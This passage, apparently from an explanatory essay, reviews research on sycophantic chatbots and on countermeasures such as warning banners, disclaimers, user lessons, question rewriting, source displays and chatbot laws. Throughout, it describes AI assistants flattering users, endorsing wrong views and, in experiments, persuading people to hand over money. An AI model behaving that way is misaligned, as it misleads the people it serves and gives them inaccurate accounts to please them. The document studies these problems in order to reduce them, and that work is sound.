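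The experiment could have missed an effect that might still be useful. Assuming that people's ratings of how far they were in the right had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a reduction of 0.20 standard deviations would be 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. In the earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues with real conflicts, people who talked to a flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than people who talked to a critical one. The warnings could therefore have removed anywhere from none to nearly a third of that difference.

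All four groups talked to a flattering chatbot. Without a group that talked to a balanced one, we can't tell how much the flattery influenced people, and so how much influence the banners could have removed. We also can't tell whether the same warning would have lowered people's opinion of a balanced chatbot just as much, which would mean that it made them more suspicious but no better at recognising flattery.

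The study also doesn't establish how many people read the banner. If only half did, the banner's average effects on opinions of the chatbot and on the chatbot's influence would both be about half its effects on those who read it.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, in which warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

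### Why a believed warning may not help

One of the three explanations Ibrahim and colleagues offer for their result is that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. Their data fit this, because neither warning made people feel less understood, validated or cared for. They also cite a 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta in which flattery affected people even though they recognised it as insincere.

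Another explanation is that people don't apply a general warning to themselves. People tend to accept that something influences others but doubt that it influences them, which psychologists call the "third-person effect". Someone might read that the chatbot agrees with users who are wrong and think the warning applies to their friends but not to them.

The remaining explanation is that a warning gives people a false sense of understanding the system, which makes them rely on it more. This fits the results less well, because both warnings, if they had any effect, slightly reduced people's feeling of being in the right. Some of the evidence for it is also weak. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, but the link it found between knowledge of AI and reliance is only a correlation, based on self-rated knowledge, and no participant was warned about the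 assistant.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with an assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences and favoured one side. The views of those who used the assistant moved towards its position. The suggestions had less effect when people only read them as ordinary text, so part of the influence may come from people putting the assistant's views into their own writing. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift.

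According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, most people who received the biased suggestions thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most completely rejected the idea that it had influenced them. People who have worked a suggestion into their own sentence may no longer think of it as the assistant's opinion, so a warning about the assistant would not lead them to discount it. Something similar could happen in an eight-turn chat about a quarrel, because the user supplies the story and much of the self-justification.

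This could also help explain why the partisan warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment did reduce persuasion. Their participants were defending a belief against ChatGPT, so a reason to doubt ChatGPT was also a reason to keep the belief. Someone a chatbot has just declared innocent has no such motive to doubt it.

### Fuller warnings about health answers

A line of small print doesn't explain what kinds of mistakes an assistant makes, or why. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared such a line with a much fuller warning in an experiment on health information with 500 American adults. The comparison group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each with a risk, a short explanation, an example conversation and an account of what was wrong with the reply.

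The cards came in four versions. They covered either the general risks of language models or risks specific to health. Some people also got cards explaining the mechanism, for example that the model generates text from probabilities and that its claims are hard to trace to a source. Everyone then watched the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness, with real ChatGPT replies from January 2026.

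The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (*d* = −0.45). This effect was much larger than that of the banners, but the cards were harder to ignore. Each one stayed up for at least five seconds, and participants had to rate its importance and report whether they already knew the information. An ordinary product could hardly require this of people with health questions.

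The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones (*d* = −0.26). The mechanism cards may have lowered it a little further (*d* = −0.21), but the effect was not significant in the main test (*p* = 0.07). Similarly, the video about next-word prediction barely changed how often people agreed with Theta.

The researchers expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use a language model for health questions. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the results varied with how much people knew about language models. Among people who saw only the small print, those who knew least were the most trusting and the most confident. With the cards, better-informed people's confidence rose, and the trust and confidence of the least informed came closer to theirs.

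The result for confidence is fairly strong statistically (*p* = 0.001) and would remain significant after a correction for the 15 such comparisons the researchers planned, but the result for trust (*p* = 0.03) would not. Both results depend on a knowledge test of only two questions.

Higher confidence isn't obviously a success. Someone who knows little about language models but feels sure when to rely on them would be better off less sure. Zhou and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone's decisions improved. Participants never had to accept or reject a medical answer, so the experiment can't show whether the cards would have helped them reject a wrong one.

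It did measure how comfortable people felt using a language model compared with a search engine. The cards shifted this preference towards search for medical questions (*d* = −0.29) and for help with living with a condition (*d* = −0.30). They made no detectable difference for emotional companionship, the only purpose for which people preferred the language model throughout. This is a problem for any warning about flattery, because people who want company are probably the most exposed to flattery.

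Participants' comments after the cards show people getting stuck at different steps:

- **Understanding.** One person took an example about privacy to mean that an AI could "pull a real person's medical records".
- **Believing.** Some thought the examples were worse than anything they had seen, and one put this down to paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. Others objected to the mechanism cards because their own assistant does sometimes give its sources or refer back to earlier messages.
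- **Applying it to oneself.** One person was not worried, being "aware of the risks in my own use", but did worry about others.
- **Acting.** Many wrote that people should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

The people who objected to the mechanism cards had a point, because users will check a statement about language models against the product they are using. If a notice says that an assistant can't trace its sources and the next reply has four links, the user may reasonably stop believing the notice.

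Zhou and colleagues connect the lack of concrete plans to earlier research on health warnings. In a meta-analysis of 127 papers, frightening messages were generally effective, but more so when they also included instructions on what to do. A warning about smoking clearly implies that people should stop, but "AI can make mistakes" could imply that they should check a drug dose, ask a doctor, or not use the assistant at all.

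### Notices tested on right and wrong answers

To find out whether a notice helps people act well, researchers have to give them good and bad advice and record which they follow. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did this with 400 people. The tasks were to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar from photographs. Participants answered each question themselves, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong by design, and answered again.

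The control group saw the advice alone. A second group saw it with a disclaimer that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For a third group, the researchers highlighted words in red or pink if the model had given them a low probability. A fourth group got an implied answer, which gave the reasoning but left participants to draw the conclusion or do the last calculation.

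The researchers counted only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer. They divided the rate at which people followed good advice, which would have improved their answer, by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means people followed both equally often, and a higher ratio means they were better at telling good advice from bad. In the table, people count as following advice on a jar if they moved their answer towards it by any amount.

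| | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Logic: ratio | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice | Jars: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 91% | 85% | 1.07 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 91% | 78% | 1.17 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 93% | 77% | 1.20 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 67% | 57% | 1.18 |

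On the logic questions, all three changes made people follow less of the bad advice. With highlighting and implied answers, people also seemed to follow less of the good advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (*p* = 0.04), and none of the changes did so for the jars. People who had to work out the implied answer for a jar often ignored it, whether it was good or bad.

The disclaimer's success is encouraging but uncertain. It is the only significant improvement among six comparisons of the ratio, or twelve if we include the other two definitions of following advice that the researchers tried for the jars. With six independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. The test also appears to be one-sided, because none of the reported *p*-values is above 0.5, even where two groups had the same rate. A two-sided test would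 give a *p*-value of about 0.08. None of the changes significantly affected how many logic questions people finally got right.

If the effect is real, the task may explain why it appeared only for the logic questions. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so they could act on "verify this information" only by thinking again. Thinking again can expose a bad argument in a logic question, but it helps little with estimating the number of jellybeans when some are hidden behind others.

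The disclaimer also had two advantages over small print. It was part of the advice itself, and people had already given their own answer. Bo and colleagues point out that answering first may make people think harder with or without a notice. They also expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as users get used to it, which an experiment with a median length of under ten minutes can't test.

Highlighting was also the only change after which people rated the advice as less accurate, less helpful and less good for their confidence. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. The colours marked words that the model might easily have replaced with others, not necessarily claims that might be false. "About" and "roughly" are nearly interchangeable, so a model may give neither a high probability even when the number that follows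 is certain. Someone who takes red to mean "probably wrong" will then doubt the wrong part of the answer.

### Notices about one particular answer

Users can't tell from a fixed notice which answers to doubt, because it appears with all of them. Checking was worth $1 of effort to the tenant who had $40 at stake and thought one answer in twenty was wrong. A fixed notice doesn't change that figure unless it leads the tenant to think errors are more common, and then checking seems more worthwhile for every answer, including the right ones.

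Now suppose that a notice appears on 60% of wrong answers and only 5% of right ones (again, invented figures). By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer with the notice is wrong is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.0775 ≈ 39%,

while the chance for an answer without it is about 2%. Checking is now worth nearly $8 when the notice appears and about 43 cents when it doesn't. The tenant can check less often and still catch most of the errors that checking would find.

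The same reasoning applies to tailored answers. A useful notice would appear when something about the user had changed the conclusion, and would identify it: "This answer used your saved memory that you rent in Leeds", or "Someone with different political views might get a different answer". No published experiment appears to have tested whether such a notice changes what people believe about an answer or how much they rely on it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already label some replies that drew on memory, but it is unknown whether these labels make users more careful.

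The assistant in the flood-barrier experiment told people that it was tailoring its answers, but it always used analogies from their field as well, so the effect of the announcement alone is unknown. It also presented the tailoring as a service and did not suggest that anyone else would hear a different conclusion.

Telling users that an answer is tailored could backfire. Yazan and colleagues cite a classification of tailored messages by Hawkins and colleagues in which openly claiming that a message is customised is a way to get people's attention. "Based on what we know about you" is a familiar line in advertising. A user who reads it above an answer might think the answer fits them better and should count for more.

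There is slight evidence that showing people their saved memories can change what they plan to do. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) reports a study of 20 people, of whom 15 knew that ChatGPT could carry information between conversations, but only 12 knew of features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Fourteen had saved memories and looked through them. One then planned to use temporary chats or turn memory off for some tasks, while others saw memory as a benefit as long as the personalisation was helpful. These are stated plans, and the participants were reviewing a whole list at a researcher's request, not reading a notice beside an answer.

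The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes two researchers' proposal that assistants should signal when they adapt a reply to the user, and let users adjust how much they adapt. A test of this signal would have to check whether people who see it still trust answers that do not depend on the user. If people stop trusting those answers too, the signal has only made them more suspicious.

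Any such notice also depends on the software being able to identify what influenced the answer. A product can record that it put a saved memory into the context. To check whether the model would have reached the same conclusion without the memory, it would generally have to generate a second answer and compare the two, and even then they might differ by chance.

### What the law requires

Most legal duties to inform users require telling people that they are dealing with an AI, which the studies found least effective. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to make this clear where a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors and suggest that they take a break. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know when they are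 interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires labels on some AI-generated and manipulated content. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026.

Neither the AI banner nor the AI label detectably changed how much a text or a chatbot influenced people. The laws can still be worthwhile, since reducing persuasion is not their only purpose. A lonely person who thinks a companion is human is mistaken about something that matters, whether or not the correction changes their opinion about a quarrel. The studies also tested adults, most of whom presumably knew what a chatbot was, so they give little guidance about a ten-year-old or someone who has been talking to the same companion for months.

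On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that restricts what chatbots do. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that the law bans 12 categories of unsafe features in companion chatbots for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. Providers must also check users' ages. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general can sue over violations and penalties can include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data.

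California has moved in the same direction. Levy also reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. The audit could examine how a chatbot replies to a child who is in the wrong, which the child could not judge from a banner.

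## Teaching users beforehand, or changing the assistant

A notice has to work within a few seconds, usually while the user is thinking about something else. A lesson beforehand gives people more time and a chance to practise. Changing the assistant could require less effort from users than either, if the assistant then looked up its answers and told everyone the same thing, as many people already assume it does.

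### Playing the part of a model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which users play a language model in training. They first choose the next piece of a text, then imitate example answers. Finally, they see two acceptable replies and pick the one that a reward model, a program that scores replies during training, would rate higher. A score on the screen rises or falls with each choice.

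In December 2025, the researchers randomly assigned American adults to play LLMimic or watch an 11-minute film about the history of AI, and analyzed data from 274 of them. Everyone then talked to one of three persuasive agents running on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money from people without naming a specific cause, and one helped them choose a New York hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured".

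The odds that an agent succeeded were 42% lower after LLMimic than after the film (*p* = 0.045). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the share of people who gave in fell by less than 42%. Of the people who watched the film, 32.4% agreed to pay the agent that gave no cause. Cutting the odds by 42% would lower that share to about 22%.

The result only just reached statistical significance, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1% to a 66% reduction in the odds. Each combination of lesson and agent had only about 45 people. Participants also knew they weren't risking any money, because the researchers told them the payments were simulated.

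LLMimic also contained lessons on persuasion. Players saw manipulative messages, wrote persuasive ones about losing weight, and learned how models use emotional appeals and personal details. After these lessons, someone will probably be suspicious of an AI that asks for money, whatever they have learned about next-word prediction. The film included no such lessons and only asked people to watch. Since the short video on next-word prediction barely changed how often people agreed with Theta, the lessons on persuasion may account for most of LLMimic's effect.

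Trust does not explain the result. It fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale among LLMimic's players and by 0.37 among those who watched the film, a difference that was not significant. The players rated their own AI literacy higher (55.2 against 51.4 out of 70), but neither literacy nor trust predicted who would resist. The banners about sycophancy had lowered people's opinion of a chatbot without reliably lowering its influence. In the LLMimic experiment, influence seems to have fallen without a matching fall in trust, which ratings alone would not have shown.

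The agents succeeded less often after LLMimic in all three scenarios, including the charity one. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may build a general resistance, which would make people harder to persuade but no better at telling a charity from a swindler. They also see signs of discernment. Players rated the hotel agent as more truthful than the film's viewers did (6.17 against 5.31). Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the agent without a cause ($43.18 against $60.82). These amounts are weak evidence because they exclude everyone who refused and the money was imaginary.

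### A short lesson that may have backfired

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a much shorter lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen read a text on how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The other 17 read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. All 36 then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them right and half wrong.

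| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% |
| Full text | 63.2% | 48.7% |

The students who read the full text rejected significantly more right answers (*p* = 0.025). They also accepted fewer wrong ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance, because with so few students the true effect could be anything from about 27 points fewer to 13 more. The gap between the two columns shrank from 25 points to 14, so the text, if anything, made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

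Students rejected wrong answers 69 times but then found the right answer in only 22 cases. If that rate was the same in both groups, the text led to about two more correct solutions for every 100 wrong answers from ChatGPT, and about 18 fewer for every 100 right ones. The study's design exaggerates the loss a little, because students could not go back to an answer they had rejected.

Short texts do not always have this effect. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin in which a short warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. From that warning, people could work out which answers to doubt. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that grew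 steadily less reliable. Urging them to be sceptical, without indicating which answers to doubt, tended to make them do worse.

In ordinary use, people may already doubt correct answers more often than they trust wrong ones. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study in which students answered quiz questions with ChatGPT, students ignored a correct suggestion and got the question wrong in 14.6% of cases. They followed an incorrect suggestion in only about 4%. The gap is partly due to ChatGPT being right more often than wrong, which gave students fewer wrong suggestions to follow.

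### Lessons with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models work and fail. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a useful answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 from classes without the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

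Pupils from the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, while the others used 66.7%. The two groups used similar shares of the complete prompts (74.4% and 79.2%). After using an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and their final work scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the others (*p* = 0.04).

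These pupils seem to have become more selective and not just more suspicious, although the workshop's effects on the two kinds of prompt did not differ significantly. The comparison is also weakened because the school chose classes by timetable, and because 27 pupils who attended the workshop, perhaps the less motivated ones, missed the test. The workshop did not cover sycophancy or checking facts against outside sources. The pupils' self-ratings on a questionnaire about AI did not predict their scores (*r* = 0.01).

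People may find it harder to defend themselves against sycophancy than against incomplete prompts. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 adults with little chatbot experience rank items for surviving in an emergency, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o, and then rank the items again. Halfway through, everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. Then 32 learned defences against it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. The other 28 learned general tips for writing prompts.

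After the specific training, GPT-4o was much less likely to repeat a person's wrong items in the same position in the ranking. But it carried over about as many wrong items in total, and people's final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. On a related measure of copying, the trained group had started higher, so part of its improvement may be a return to the average. Both groups had also heard about sycophancy, so the study can't show the effect of that knowledge alone.

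Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a model may repeat a user's errors simply because their presence in the conversation makes the same words more likely to come up again. If so, asking the model for criticism helps only partly, because the error is still in the context.

Using an assistant for longer is no substitute for a lesson. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that people judged misinformation more accurately while a chatbot was helping them, but their accuracy without it declined over four weeks. We know even less about how long the effects of a lesson last, because Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after only two days, and the other experiments with lessons tested people in the same session.

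### Whether a little knowledge gives a false sense of control

Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people at every skill level overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT, and the most AI-literate overestimated theirs the most. This correlation doesn't show that lessons cause overconfidence, because confident people may be more drawn to learning about AI.

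People who learned how a writing assistant works tended to accept more of its planted errors, as we would expect if the lesson gave them a false sense of control. The Estonian students also felt that they had learned how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they were no more confident in their answers than the comparison group, and they rejected more of ChatGPT's answers. In both cases, the lesson seems to have changed how readily people accepted answers in general, but they needed a way to tell which ones to accept. The French pupils had practised this on real replies, which may be why they did better.

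### Turning statements into questions

A company can also reduce sycophancy without teaching users anything. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as ten statements. Some were plain, and others began with "I believe", "I am convinced" or the same phrases about "the user". Half of the ten denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times, and two models graded the replies from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and other signs of sycophancy.

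Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Among statements, scores rose with the certainty the user expressed and were higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

Part of the gap arises because a plain question contains no opinion to flatter. As a remedy, the researchers instructed a model to rewrite each statement as a question and answer that instead. In a two-step version, a separate model did the rewriting, so the answering model received only the question. By their estimates, telling a model not to be sycophantic cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 46%, while rewriting cut them by about 62% in one step and about 81% in two.

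This automates hiding which way you lean, but the experiment used single messages, with no earlier conversation or saved memory that could reveal it. The topics had no clear right answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewriting makes replies more accurate. It also involved no human users, whose decisions might not improve even if the replies did.

Ending a message with a question mark is not enough either. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Each test covered both options so that a model's own preference would cancel out. The table shows how often the models said yes.

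| What the user asks about | Neutral question | Statement ending in "right?" | Statement ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Luna is the better choice | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Whether to go with Luna | 71% | 54% | 75% |

When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and rose in 105 of the 106 models. A rewriting tool therefore has to remove the user's preference as well as change the grammar.

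Parikh's results also complicate the finding that certainty increases sycophancy, because the confident "right?" drew less agreement than the tentative "maybe?". Compared with the neutral question in the top row, "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 in the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. One-word answers about cats may not predict what an assistant will write about a divorce, and a "no" might be a refusal to choose. Still, a rule about phrasing that users learn this year could be wrong for next year's model, whereas a company can retest its rewriting tool with every release.

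### Assistants that show what they used

An assistant that always searched before answering would make the most common folk theory truer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes CORA, a dermatology assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, searches again if it hasn't found enough, and then answers with citations. On questions from case reports published after the models' training, CORA raised GPT-5's accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5%, and that of the weaker Gemma 3 from 37.5% to 60.2%. But these figures cover only the 44% of questions for which CORA found enough material. On the rest, an assistant that only looked things up would have to say it had no answer.

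Forty-six physicians then answered 16 questions each, first alone and again with CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and their behaviour varied greatly with that judgement.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
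| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it. Still, their reliance on sources was mostly sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. The danger arises when a source seems to support a wrong answer and even an expert gives up a right one.

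A display can also point out what the sources do not support. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, an interface that splits a reply about scientific papers into separate claims, marks those the papers do not support, and lists claims from the papers that the reply left out. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit text written by a language model, and did a similar task with ordinary citations. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail but did not change significantly more of its text. The amount of editing is a rough measure of reliance, since a careful reader may find nothing to correct. The participants were also short of time and found the interface cluttered.

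Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite two laboratory studies in which signs of the model's uncertainty reduced over-reliance or helped people catch errors. But such signs can also mislead people, as the red and pink highlighting of words seems to have done.

Displays that show which memories an assistant used are newer. One person interviewed for Zhang and colleagues' 2025 study complained that the system "won't tell you which memory was used". VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that ChatGPT had begun to list the memories it used and let users correct or delete them. VentureBeat warned companies that the list is ChatGPT's own account and may not match their records of what the software actually fetched.

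ChatGPT also has a setting that comes closer to what many users assume. According to OpenAI, people who open a temporary chat can choose "Unpersonalized", which keeps existing memories and standing instructions out of the conversation. A tenant could ask about rent control several times there and several times in an ordinary chat, to allow for chance, and compare the answers. But the tenant would have to know that the setting exists.

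### When people want agreement

Many people would not enjoy a less agreeable assistant. Users of the objective version of GPT-5.4-mini found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and a company that makes its assistant blunter may lose users to a rival. Dubois and colleagues warn that reducing sycophancy too far could remove empathy where people need it, and that automatic rewriting could change what a user meant. Someone who writes "I failed my father before he died" is not asking whether that is true, and it would be cruel for an assistant to turn it into a yes-or-no question and weigh the evidence.

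Some tailoring also makes answers better, as when an assistant tells a tenant about the law in their city. An assistant that gave everyone identical answers would be easy to understand but much less useful.

But an honest default can still be adjustable. Users could choose the tone, the length and which memories the assistant may use, and they could ask for comfort or for the best case on one side. None of this requires the assistant to change its verdict when they ask for one. A tenant who requests the case against a landlord knows that the answer will be one-sided and can discount it, but would have no reason to do so if the assistant gave the same answer unasked because of ten earlier complaints. Dubois and colleagues similarly recommend exceptions for settings in which people explicitly want reassurance.

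An assistant's tone can affect whether people accept its verdict. People accepted more wrong answers from the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!", so a user who chooses a warm assistant may also become easier to mislead. But that user has at least chosen the warmth instead of getting it by default.

### Who should do the work

Lessons put most of the burden on users, who have to find the time, remember the lesson in the middle of a conversation, and learn again when the product changes. Fifteen minutes for each of the roughly 130 million American adults who use chatbots would total more than 30 million hours, and those who most need the lesson may be the least likely to take it. A company can build a display of sources or memories, but users still have to read it. Changing the default requires no effort from users, but they can't see whether the change works, and any mistake in it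 affects everyone at once. Outsiders therefore need to test it, as in the independent audits that California will require for children's safety.

The same finding can support either approach. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* web page advises developers to add a rewriting instruction to their assistants and users to ask questions instead of stating beliefs. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* presents the research to British policymakers as a reason to prioritize digital and AI literacy. Users who ask a plain question get the least sycophantic replies, but they have to remember to do it every time, whereas a developer can add a sentence to the hidden instructions once.

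It makes sense to divide the work by who has the relevant information. Only the company can see everything that entered the context, and it can easily test whether a user's politics or complaints change the assistant's verdict, which no lesson would let a user see from a single reply. Schools can teach people to recognise an inadequate answer and ask a better question, as the French workshop apparently did. Users know how serious a mistake would be for them, and whether they want advice or sympathy. A company can ensure that a tenant's anger doesn't alter the assistant's account of rent law, but the tenant still has to decide whether $1,200 is worth a call to the city's housing office.
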